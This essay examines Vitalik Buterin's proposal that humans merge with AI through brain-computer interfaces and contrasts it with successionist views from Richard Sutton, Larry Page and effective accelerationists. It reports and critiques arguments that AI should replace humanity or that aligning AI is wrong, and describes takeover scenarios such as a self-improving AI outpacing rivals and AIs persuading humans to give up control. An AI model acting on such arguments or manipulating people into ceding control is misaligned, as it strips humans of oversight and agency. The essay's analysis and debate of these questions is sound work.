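# Vitalik Buterin's proposal that humans merge with AI, and the view that AI should succeed humanity

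## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

The dispute is over whether people should keep machines as tools, merge with them, or let them take over if they become far more capable than humans. Brad Carson, a former US congressman, wants AI to stay a tool, while Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues that people should merge with it. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, holds that AI may rightly take humanity's place, as do some followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for developing technology as fast as possible. Other people say that Google's co-founder Larry Page holds this view too.

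Carson made his case at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The symposium was about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them, and its guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organiser, Dan Faggella, told Carson that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Successionists are the minority elsewhere. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes the outlook of Page and Sutton as a niche position in the AI world, though one with influential believers.

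### The basic terms

Superintelligence usually means AI "that far exceeds the capability of the best humans across all domains", in the words of Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). An argument about merging needs a slightly wider definition that covers any mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Such a mind could be an AI built from scratch or a system that includes a person, which is what Buterin hopes for.

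Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to, including in situations its makers did not foresee. Anyone who wants AI to be a tool needs alignment to work. The successionists Samuel describes think even trying to align AI is wrong, because AIs could become morally superior to people.

Uploading means copying a person's mind so that it runs on a computer. This would involve scanning a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, building a model of how those cells behave, and running the model. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether the result would be the same person or only a very good copy. Some people in the AI industry still take the prospect seriously. Torres (2026) notes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up with the company Nectome to have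 his brain digitised if he dies too early.

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence would be acceptable or good. People who hold it often add that the replacement is bound to happen, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* defines successionist ideologies as those that present it as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". But a person can expect the replacement and hate it, so believing it is inevitable does not by itself make someone a successionist. For example, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects an AI to rule over people permanently but is only resigned to it, saying "It's not my preferred outcome".

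People in San Francisco call the future he expects "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. People in such a world could be safe, healthy and rich, but they would lack human agency, the power to make the decisions that shape the future. Much of the dispute is about how much that power matters once people are well looked after.

The press took up the question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that executives at competing companies were attacking a view she attributed to people inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human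 free will" and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such denials amount to a plan. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he writes that he knows of only one alternative to handover that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI in the first place. Buterin's proposal is an attempt at another alternative, in which superintelligence arrives and people still make the decisions.

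### How a brain-computer interface works

Merging would begin with a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain to a computer. FXStreet (2023), reporting on Buterin's proposal, called it a communication pathway. A BCI can read signals from the brain, send signals to it, or do both.

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses about a thousandth of a second long. An electrode can read this activity by picking up the pulses of cells close to it, or the combined voltage of many cells further away. Electronics amplify and digitise the signal, and software reduces it to numbers, such as how many pulses each electrode detected in the last fiftieth of a second.

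Those numbers mean nothing until someone has matched them to what the user was trying to do. So engineers ask the user to attempt known tasks, such as moving a cursor to a target or saying a sentence shown on a screen, and record the brain activity that goes with each attempt. From these pairs they train a decoder, a statistical model that turns activity into commands or text. For a cursor the simplest decoder is a weighted sum,

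v = Wx + b,

where x is the list of pulse counts at a given moment and v is the velocity the user seems to intend. Training picks the weights W and the constants b that make the errors over the recorded attempts as small as possible. Decoders for speech use neural networks instead. The network estimates which speech sound the user is attempting from one moment to the next, and a language model then finds the likeliest words. The user watches the output and adjusts, and engineers retrain the decoder now and then because the signals drift.

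A decoder of this kind picks up what its training covered, usually attempted movement or attempted speech. It does not read thoughts in general.

A device writes to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. Doctors use this deep in the brain to treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and researchers have stimulated the brain's touch area so that a person controlling a robotic arm feels contact in the fingers. Touch is a favourable case because scientists know which patch of the brain's surface corresponds to which part of the body, but they have no comparable map for facts, arguments or plans. This matters for merging because a device that only reads the brain is in effect a better keyboard, and the person still has to take in the computer's answer through the eyes and ears.

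Devices also differ in where they sit. Surgeons place implants inside the skull, either in the brain tissue, where an electrode can pick out single neurons, or on the brain's surface, where it registers groups of them. A cap of electrodes on the scalp needs no surgery, but bone and skin weaken and blur the signal. Magnetic pulses through the skull can write to the brain from outside, but also much less precisely than implants. How much information present devices carry bears on whether merged humans could keep up with AI.

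### Changing humans and replacing them

Transhumanism is the belief that people can and should use technology to remake their own bodies and minds. Globaia dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Transhumanists hope to live much longer, think better and eventually upload their minds to computers. Samuel tentatively counts Elon Musk among them, at least as he was when he said he had founded the brain-implant company Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI. Transhumanists differ from successionists, who are content for something else to replace humans.

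Merging is easy to distinguish from succession while the changes happen to living bodies, because a person with a BCI is still that person, with the same brain. Uploading removes the brain, so an upload, like an AI, is software on a computer. If everybody uploaded, no biological humans would be left, which is also how a successionist's future might end. The remaining difference is that uploads descend from people. Torres contrasts "transformed versions" of human beings with AIs that engineers build from nothing and that displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

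Descent is a matter of degree, though. Someone could edit an upload, speed it up and join it to AI components until very little of the original person took part in its decisions. Successionists can also claim descent. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. By that reasoning, almost any AI trained on human writing would count as a descendant, even though no particular person survives in the training text. It seems better to ask whether particular people continue and still have a say. A faithful upload meets that standard, a heavily rebuilt one may not, and an AI that has only learned from human text does not.

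Torres thinks the distinction matters less than it appears to, because biological humanity probably disappears either way. They divide the process into two steps, creating or becoming a posthuman species and then letting that species replace humanity. Many people accept the first step and reject the second. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and considers it implausible because posthumans would run everything, and ordinary humans would use up resources while being useless to them. This forecast about motives could be wrong, since beings who began as people might go on caring about the relatives who stayed as they were. But the objection is still relevant to Buterin's proposal, because a merger that keeps some humans in power need not keep all of them there. One biologist at the New York symposium who was enthusiastic about merging told Samuel that only a select group would make it through.

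### Buterin's essay of November 2023

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) appeared on 27 November, during a heated public argument about how fast to build AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as "Based Beff Jezos", had started e/acc the year before, and its following was growing quickly. In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which called for technology and markets with as little restraint as possible. Andreessen imagined 50 billion people settling other planets, and he wrote of humanity "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us", as Jones (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*. He also listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". On 17 November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff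 threatened to leave.

Reporters disagreed about which of these events Buterin was answering. Fortune (2023) presented the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen. The cryptocurrency publication Unchained took it as a response specifically to the rift at OpenAI, which it described as a fight between e/acc and effective altruists, members of a movement for doing the most good, many of whom fear advanced AI. Fortune's reading fits the text better. Buterin begins with the manifesto and uses its key word in his title, before mentioning OpenAI as a similar debate that people had acted out. When he returns to OpenAI later, he complains that five board members held great power and would not explain how they used it, which does not amount to support for either faction.

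Buterin doesn't name Sutton or Page in the essay. He mentions Verdon, by pseudonym, as the author of a summary of e/acc. Buterin was responding to Andreessen and the wider debate about AI, and readers have to draw the contrast between his position and Sutton's or Page's themselves.

Early in the essay, Buterin shows three pictures of a path. The anti-technology picture has safety behind and dystopia ahead. The accelerationist picture has dangers behind and utopia ahead. Buterin's own picture also has dangers behind, but several paths lead forward, and some of them are bad.

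Buterin agrees with Andreessen about the past. His chart of life expectancy over the last century shows the effects of the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the overall rise is far larger, and he concludes that delaying technology by even ten years does enormous harm. They disagree about whether progress goes in the right direction without intervention. Buterin's example is the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments acted through the Montreal Protocol. He thinks AI calls for more care than any earlier technology because it is a new type of mind that could become "the new apex species on the planet", a position Andreessen had given to humans.

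Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves ahead of those that help attackers, especially protective technologies that work without a powerful central authority. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for telling truth from misinformation. Effective altruists had already written about a similar idea, which they called "differential technology development". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, considers the essay a thoughtful account of what taking that idea seriously would involve, and better thought through than many similar visions. He also notes that Buterin says the pursuit of profit will not pick the right technologies, but does not really specify how markets would have to change.

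Buterin raises the idea of merging late in the essay, under the heading "A happy path: merge with the AIs?", after conceding that better defences do not by themselves deal with superintelligent AI. A reader can therefore accept d/acc, with its vaccines and secure software, and still reject brain implants.

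## Buterin's case for merging with AI

Buterin wants people to merge with AI because he expects superintelligence to run the world whether they do or not. He made the argument in *My techno-optimism* and expanded on it in 2024, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. It goes like this:

1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to find and stop every small group that tries.
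2. Humans using ordinary tools could not hold their own against it.
3. Even if the AI were friendly, people would have about as much say over the future as pets have over a household.
4. Competition pushes the same way, because groups that hand their decisions to machines will beat groups that insist on making their own.
5. So if people want to keep their agency, the superintelligence has to be human, and merging is a way to get there.

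Buterin told Wiblin that his forecast for the arrival of superintelligence was very wide, with some weight on five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred. But he thought a pause could only delay it, since in the very long run "even a laptop is going to be ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and that people needed to know what the extra time was for. He was also unsure of his own answer. He saw merging as one hopeful route and thought people should probably explore about ten at once.

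### Why a friendly AI is not enough

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent, slightly lower than a year earlier. His case for merging doesn't depend on that estimate. Even if AI killed nobody and no government used it to set up a tyranny, he said, individuals would still have "basically no agency", because AIs far smarter than them would decide what happens.

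While writing the essay, Buterin asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. He considers Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in great comfort alongside superintelligent AIs called Minds. Buterin reads the Minds as completely in charge and the humans as their pawns. He quotes the critic Gavin Leech, who says that even the apparent human heroes usually turn out to be agents of an AI. Leech's rare exception is Zakalwe, who can do the immoral things the Minds don't want to do themselves.

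Buterin doubts that people could simply insist on staying in charge, because a human giving orders to a superintelligent machine would know and understand less than the machine. A civilisation that kept humans in control would therefore lose ground to one that didn't. The machines might also persuade people to give up control. Buterin asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that with enough time most people could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

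Nielsen finds this plausible but too broad, and gives chess as an example. Chess is very competitive and computers are vastly better at it than people, yet humans still run the game and show no sign of losing the world championship to machines. But chess has organisers who can keep computers out and an audience that likes watching people. A company whose managers are slower than its rival's software has no such protection, and neither does an army. The example is a good reason to think humans can keep control where somebody enforces a rule that they must, but not much reason to think they can keep it in a market or a war.

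Nielsen's point that people already live inside systems much larger than themselves is harder to answer. He thinks anyone who defends building superintelligence by asking "but what if China did it first?" has already given up a lot of agency to something superhuman. If he is right, Buterin is comparing an AI-run future with a degree of human control that most people have never had.

### A single world project

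One way to keep superintelligence in check would be to let only one body build it. Buterin grants that this would avoid a race and let somebody press a kill switch if something went wrong. He mentions a proposal for a multinational consortium, which he thinks would naturally become a minimal world government. He also discusses the "pivotal act", in which people build an AI that does one thing to make the world safer and then stops. His example in the interview was an AI that completes the d/acc programme of defensive technology and burns every chip farm, which would give humanity a few more decades.

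His main practical objection is that people don't trust anyone to run such a project. In November 2023 Buterin ran polls on three platforms about a hypothetical technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely. He asked whether people would prefer a single entity to monopolise it with a ten-year head start, or a ten-year delay for everybody. On each platform he asked this separately about a corporation, a government and a multinational body. The majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them.

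Nielsen sympathises with the voters but points to a big selection effect. Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising. The nine results probably aren't independent evidence either, since Buterin's audiences on the three platforms are likely to be similar. The question also left out who would enforce a ten-year delay worldwide, which might take an authority about as powerful as the ones people were voting against.

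Buterin gave Wiblin a better argument for widespread distrust, one that doesn't depend on who follows Buterin online. Many countries ban American technology, partly because their governments would rather do the spying themselves, but also because people fear that the United States will spy on them. Someone who could accept their own government running the world might not accept a major government picked at random.

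Buterin also has his own reasons to fear a monopoly. Rulers have always needed many people to watch the population and fight for them, and those people could refuse. AI could do much of that work. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools would let an elite of 500, or even a board of five, keep tight control of a country. A world AI project that went wrong could leave a few humans in power and cause the loss of agency he wants to prevent.

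### Many competing AIs

People who oppose a single AI project often favour what Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", where many companies, countries and individuals have their own AIs and none gets far ahead of the rest. He says this would be healthier by any political theory based on human history, but he worries, partly for mathematical reasons, that it wouldn't last.

Suppose one AI has a capability of 1.2 and its rival has 1.0, on some scale where bigger means more powerful. If both double every year, the leader stays exactly 1.2 times as capable. Now suppose that a more capable AI is also better at improving itself, so that each year an AI of size x grows to x(1 + x). The small lead then gets larger and larger:

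| Year | Leader, doubling | Rival, doubling | Ratio | Leader, self-improving | Rival, self-improving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.64 | 2 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 1.2 | 9.61 | 6 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 8 | 1.2 | 101.95 | 42 | 2.43 |

Growth in the right-hand columns is faster than exponential because the growth rate rises. Buterin told Wiblin that the worst case is a sudden jump. Whoever first discovers, say, nanotechnology or a way to get a hundred times more computing power could immediately use it to find the next improvements before anyone else, and then take over everything.

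Even the stable case, exponential growth, is fragile, because the ratio stays fixed only if everyone grows at the same rate. But these calculations leave out copying. If rivals can quickly steal or reproduce the leader's discoveries, the gap may shrink, depending on how fast ideas spread compared with how fast the leader has new ones. As evidence that leads tend to grow, Buterin cites his experience of trying to stop any one group from dominating within Ethereum, and the many markets that have become natural monopolies. Nielsen agrees, and says that information economies are very often winner-take-all or winner-take-most.

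Merging doesn't get rid of this problem. If augmented people can use their abilities to augment themselves further, those who start early could keep widening their lead over everyone else, as the leading AI does in the table, though the winners would at least be human.

### From better tools to uploading

Buterin's route to merging begins with software that people use through a keyboard and mouse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described making pictures for his blog with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. One prompt was enough if he only wanted something dazzling, but to get the picture he had in mind, he often needed twenty rounds of erasing parts of the image and asking the AI to redraw them. He wants developers to focus on tools like this, where a person keeps directing the result.

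Eye and ear tracking and a little brain scanning would come next, so that the computer could respond to more than clicks and typing. These would lead to BCIs, which Buterin expects to cut the round-trip time for messages between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. BCIs would also reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to look up facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. Meanwhile, advances in biology might improve the brain directly.

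Uploading is the last stage, and Buterin admits that the later stages get weird. He calls it the ultimate d/acc for physical security, because people could make data backups instead of having to protect "squishy human bodies". A backup would protect someone only if the restored copy were the same person. Uploading would also create a new danger, because someone who stole the data could run a copy of the person.

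Buterin thinks this route could be safer as well as better for human agency. If a person gives feedback at each step of a decision, there is less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, so the AI is less likely to do something completely contrary to human values on its own. This depends on people staying involved. His own argument about competition implies that they will be tempted to stop checking and let the AI decide alone, so a BCI would have to make checking quick and easy enough to be worth doing. Wiblin doubted that a human part could ever help the machine rather than hinder it.

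A device that reads from and writes to people's minds is an obvious target for abuse, and some of its effects may be irreversible. Buterin therefore wants a security-minded open-source movement to take the lead, and he asked Wiblin's listeners whether they would like Microsoft and Google, or Huawei, to upload their minds. He accepts that brain-computer interfaces may give powerful people an advantage over everyone else. But he thinks superintelligent AIs operating independently of humans would make all these problems worse, and that people who can use ChatGPT are already enhanced compared with those who can't.

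Nielsen is more pessimistic about open source. He is free in principle to change his web browser, but in practice he is stuck with what its makers give him, and only a tiny fraction of people have the skills and resources to do otherwise. As technology becomes a bigger part of people's lives, he expects them to depend more on whoever makes the tools. He thinks a superintelligent AI that could rewrite the browser on request would help only a bit, because saying precisely what you want is also a skill. Still, published code would let independent experts check a brain implant for hidden access, even if most of its users never read the code.

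### Something for developers to do

Buterin also has a political reason for liking this path. As he sees it, the AI safety movement mainly tells AI developers to just stop. They can work on alignment instead, but he wrote in 2023 that this lacked economic incentives. Meanwhile, e/acc tells them they are already heroes. He wants to offer them profitable things to build, if they are much more selective about what they build.

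He told Wiblin that if BCIs attracted billions of dollars from investors, the resulting industry would have its own reasons to argue that AI fully separate from humans is the dangerous kind. He said people in AI find it hard to believe that they are doing harm but easy to believe that someone else's type of AI is harmful. A BCI industry could make use of that tendency. It could also exaggerate what its products do and claim that people were still in control when they weren't.

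Nielsen finds the appeal to developers attractive but doubts it is enough. Safety and security benefit everyone, including people who don't pay for them, so markets supply too little of both. He notes that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. The problem seems slightly different for BCIs, because customers will pay for a device that helps them think or work, which should get the early stages of the roadmap built. But they have less reason to pay extra for a version that keeps humanity as a whole in charge.

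### The value of keeping humans in charge

Buterin ends *My techno-optimism* with a defence of humanity. Some people say that humans are bad because they cheat, wage war and wipe out other species. He replies, "compared to what?" A cat will never give up eating mice on ethical principle, and the Sun, which cannot think, is getting brighter and will make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years. He calls humans "the brightest star" in the known universe because, though often cruel, they are the only thing he knows of that sometimes makes an earnest effort to care about what is good and to act on it. If any earthly life still exists in two billion years, he writes, human efforts such as space travel and geoengineering will have saved it.

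Buterin compares humans with cats and the Sun, which doesn't show that nothing better than humans could exist. A successionist might say that an AI could care about the good more consistently than people do. Nielsen, who loved the passage, suggests that many kinds of posthuman might make a brighter star. Buterin does give a reason to be careful with humans, since they are the only beings known to care about the good and nobody knows whether their replacements would.

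Someone could agree with all of this and still be happy to let AI take over the decisions. Wiblin told Buterin that he had enjoyed his childhood, when he didn't understand what his parents were doing but they kept him safe and let him play. He said that living that way again might be a little embarrassing, but he could imagine getting used to it. On this view, humanity would have done its work by creating beings who could do the rest better.

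Buterin replied that this varies from person to person, but that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep. He gave the example of people with tens of millions of dollars who could afford to be treated like kings for life but keep working because they want to do bigger things. Wiblin objected that such people get far more than their share of news coverage, while those who are content with a quiet family life go unnoticed. Wiblin seems right. People who make that much money are likely to be unusually ambitious, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what everyone else wants. Leech also thinks that only a few people need to be needed so badly that they would give up comfort for it.

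But as Wiblin himself pointed out, the argument may hold even if most people don't feel this way, because those who do will be the ones who pursue merging. Buterin also wondered how contented people would feel if they could never have an impact again. Wiblin's parents were also raising someone who would grow up and make his own decisions, whereas people who accepted a permanent childhood would have no way of getting their power back if the AIs stopped being kind.

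### What Buterin has said since

Buterin has kept returning to human agency since 2023, but he has not always discussed merging. In *d/acc: one year later*, his January 2025 review of d/acc's first year, Buterin (2025) again warned that superintelligent AI built in the wrong way could leave humans irreversibly disempowered. The essay lists BCIs as one use of open-source imaging tools, in an account of the year's progress that also covers vaccines and indoor air quality. BCIs had a much larger role in his earlier proposal, as the first big step towards human superintelligence.

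In August 2025, Buterin discussed brain-computer interfaces alongside AI whose work people can edit. In February 2026, he warned against lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. Both remarks fit his earlier safety argument, in which a person keeps correcting the machine as it works. A short feedback distance doesn't require an implant, so someone can follow this advice without wanting to merge with AI.

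*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) is a May 2026 interview about agency in everyday life, from the podcast of Andreessen's venture capital firm. The speakers discuss "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. They also discuss the risk of relying too much on automation, and why learning and thinking for oneself, which people can already do with ordinary brains, may matter more as AI improves.

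Buterin's latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), answers the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended "Plan C". Under this plan, the AI companies that care most about safety get as far ahead as they can, then use their lead to make a superintelligent AI safe before others catch up. Buterin objects that everyone thinks they are the good guys. He borrows a principle from Alexander's older writing, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expects that if several laboratories followed Plan C, they would start treating one another as threats and race. He had earlier objected to a monopoly with a head start, and he now applies that objection to companies that say they would use the head start well.

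In his reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he doesn't think the better side should then surrender unilaterally, any more than Ukraine should.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) doesn't list merging among the remedies it reports from Buterin's essay. He wants to spread defensive AI tools widely so that no organisation has a decisive advantage, and he suggests dividing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between places under different governments. The article also lists cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He sympathises with laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that publish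 their weights for anyone to use. This brings him closer to the world of many competing AIs that he called unstable in 2023. Wide access to defensive tools might slow a leader down, but it wouldn't stop the lead from growing if AI improved itself as he feared then.

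## The case for accepting AI as humanity's successor

Richard Sutton expects much the same future as Buterin but is far happier about it. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In a July 2023 talk he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

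Sutton predicts who will hold power and judges that people should be proud of the result. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the judgement, as Buterin more or less does.

### Sutton's prediction

Sutton explained his reasoning in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and that people don't agree on how to run the world. He expects researchers to eventually figure out how intelligence works, and to reach superintelligence because they won't stop at the human level. Over time, he says, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable.

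He made the same four points in Shanghai in September 2025. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he added that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it. But people who sell AI benefit from playing down the danger, so looking at motives doesn't help much in judging the danger.

Patel accepted all four points, but two of them seem weaker than Sutton suggests. Governments can ban one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. They signed the Montreal Protocol, Buterin's example of successful intervention, despite disagreeing about much else. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to maintain, because cheating would bring larger gains and the equipment may eventually be widely available. Still, the lack of a world government makes succession more likely without making it inevitable.

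The claim that power goes to the most intelligent also fits poorly among humans, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. It fits better between species, as chimpanzees are stronger than people but survive only where people leave them room. Superintelligent AI might be at least as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees. Even then, the claim only predicts who will be in charge, not whether everyone else will die, live comfortably or join those in charge.

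Sutton heard doubts about inevitability in 2023, when he discussed AI's future with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, at a University of Toronto conference. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat lists among the points of agreement that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. If so, people may have more say over succession than Sutton's four points imply.

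### Why he thinks people should be proud

Sutton doesn't claim that his prediction proves the outcome will be good, and he is right not to, because something inevitable can still be bad. He told Patel that succession could go well or badly, and that people could see AIs as offspring to celebrate or as strangers to be horrified by. He said this "feels to me like a choice".

So he needs other reasons, and offers several. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. But scientists could be proud of understanding intelligence without wanting to hand the world over to what they built, just as a physicist can be proud of understanding nuclear fission without wanting a war.

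His broader reason is about the history of the universe, which he divides into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Living things can replicate without understanding what they copy, as when parents have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. A designer who did know could change a mind deliberately and quickly, and the resulting AIs could then design further AIs.

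Being new and important doesn't seem enough to make a stage in this sequence good. Today's AIs also don't fit the description very well. Engineers design the training process but don't fully understand the resulting systems, and Patel gave this as one of his worries about AIs gaining so much power so fast.

Sutton also thinks the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that Russians in the early twentieth century had good reasons to be fed up with the tsar, but should have asked what kind of change they were supporting. He also did not think that treating AIs as family would be enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would be relaxed about handing power to a future generation of them.

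Sutton answered that people should avoid feeling entitled to a good future just because they were here first. In his view, they control very little of what happens to the universe, so they should concentrate on their own lives and families. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go a particular way. This argument works against someone who wants to plan the next million years, but less well against someone who only wants AI not to push their family aside, which is one of the local goals Sutton recommends.

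### Children and citizens

Sutton often compares AIs with children. In the Wall Street Journal essay excerpted by Slashdot, he asks whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

Most parents would refuse the button. But although a child grows up among billions of people of roughly equal strength, under laws that apply to everyone, parents still try to raise someone who won't hurt others. Patel suggested doing the same with AI, by giving it good values without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. Patel thought there weren't, but said people still manage to teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

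Sutton then added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. He called this condition very important, but it conflicts with his prediction. He expects succession partly because humanity cannot make a joint decision. If that is right, most people will never get the chance to agree to succession, and the change will be voluntary only for those who build the AI.

At the Toronto conference, Sutton proposed treating some AIs as citizens. Rifat reports that Sutton found it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He argued that people with different goals mostly live together in peace, so humans and AIs could too, without perfect alignment. But AIs differ from people in ways that weaken this comparison. For example, an AI citizen that could make a million copies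 of itself would make any system of one person, one vote unworkable.

Agüera y Arcas supported Sutton by saying there were virtually no recorded cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be true of deliberate extermination, but humans have unintentionally driven many species extinct by hunting them or taking their land for other uses.

### Where Sutton and Buterin part

Sutton and Buterin both expect superintelligence to hold power, and neither trusts a central authority to control it. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton says the politics of AI is like the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety". He prefers decentralised cooperation. Buterin wrote in January 2025 that the defence he had in mind was more like democratic Switzerland than a feudal lord's castle. His other model was Zomia, a highland region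 of Asia where people long lived largely outside state control.

Buterin and Sutton differ over whether decentralisation would last without help. Buterin told 80,000 Hours he fears that a small lead in AI would grow until one AI took over. Sutton seems to rely on cooperation continuing, although his rule that power goes to the most intelligent would favour whichever AI got ahead.

Sutton doesn't rule out the outcome Buterin prefers, in which humans merge with AI. In 2022 he urged researchers in Alberta to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence", according to Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022). In the interview with Patel, he twice named augmented humans as possible successors. It matters enormously to Buterin whether humans create such beings or become them, because he thinks people keep their agency only if they are part of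 the superintelligence. Sutton would apparently be content with either outcome.

Sutton also gave Patel a warning about AIs that is relevant to merging. He imagined an AI sending out copies of itself to learn and then absorbing what they had learned. The new material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and he said "you can lose your mind this way". A person who connected their brain closely to an AI would run a similar risk, and would find it harder to restore an earlier version of their mind.

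### Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk

The best-known remark in favour of succession is Larry Page's accusation that Elon Musk was a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours their own species, because Musk preferred humans to future digital life. Page made it at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, according to a Business Insider account quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. The disagreement apparently ended their friendship.

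Vox also mentions the accusation, and other journalists say Page has dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". But these accounts are secondhand, and none includes an argument in Page's own words. An exchange at a party in which Musk gets the last word is weak evidence of exactly what Page believes, but it does show what they disagreed about. Page apparently thought that preferring humans was a prejudice, and Musk didn't think he had to justify that preference.

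### What effective accelerationists believe

Effective accelerationists start their argument from physics. Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author who calls himself bayeslord wrote the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They say that life exists because matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy and use it up. They take this idea, "dissipative adaptation", from the physicist Jeremy England.

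The physics behind it is a result about how hard a process is to reverse. For a small system driven by an outside source of energy, it says that

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(S/k),

where S is the entropy a process produces, roughly how much it spreads energy out, and k is a constant. If S is large, the process is overwhelmingly more likely to happen than to run backwards. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and produces more entropy. They therefore want to follow what they call the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

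This conclusion goes beyond the formula, which compares a process with its own reverse. To compare two different futures, a physicist would also need to know how easily each could come about and be undone. A forest fire produces a lot of entropy but no intelligence. The physics allows intelligent life to spread but doesn't show that it must.

Even if it did, the universe's tendencies would not determine what people should do. A contributor to the discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc?* says that assuming otherwise is the naturalistic fallacy, and complains that accelerationists respond by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That answer also makes it hard to explain why the movement exists, since a certain outcome wouldn't need accelerationists' help. If their help makes a difference, resistance could too.

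*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's founding text, states that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists. A website promoting e/acc went further, disclaiming any affinity for "biological humans or even the human mind structure" in a passage that Business Insider quoted.

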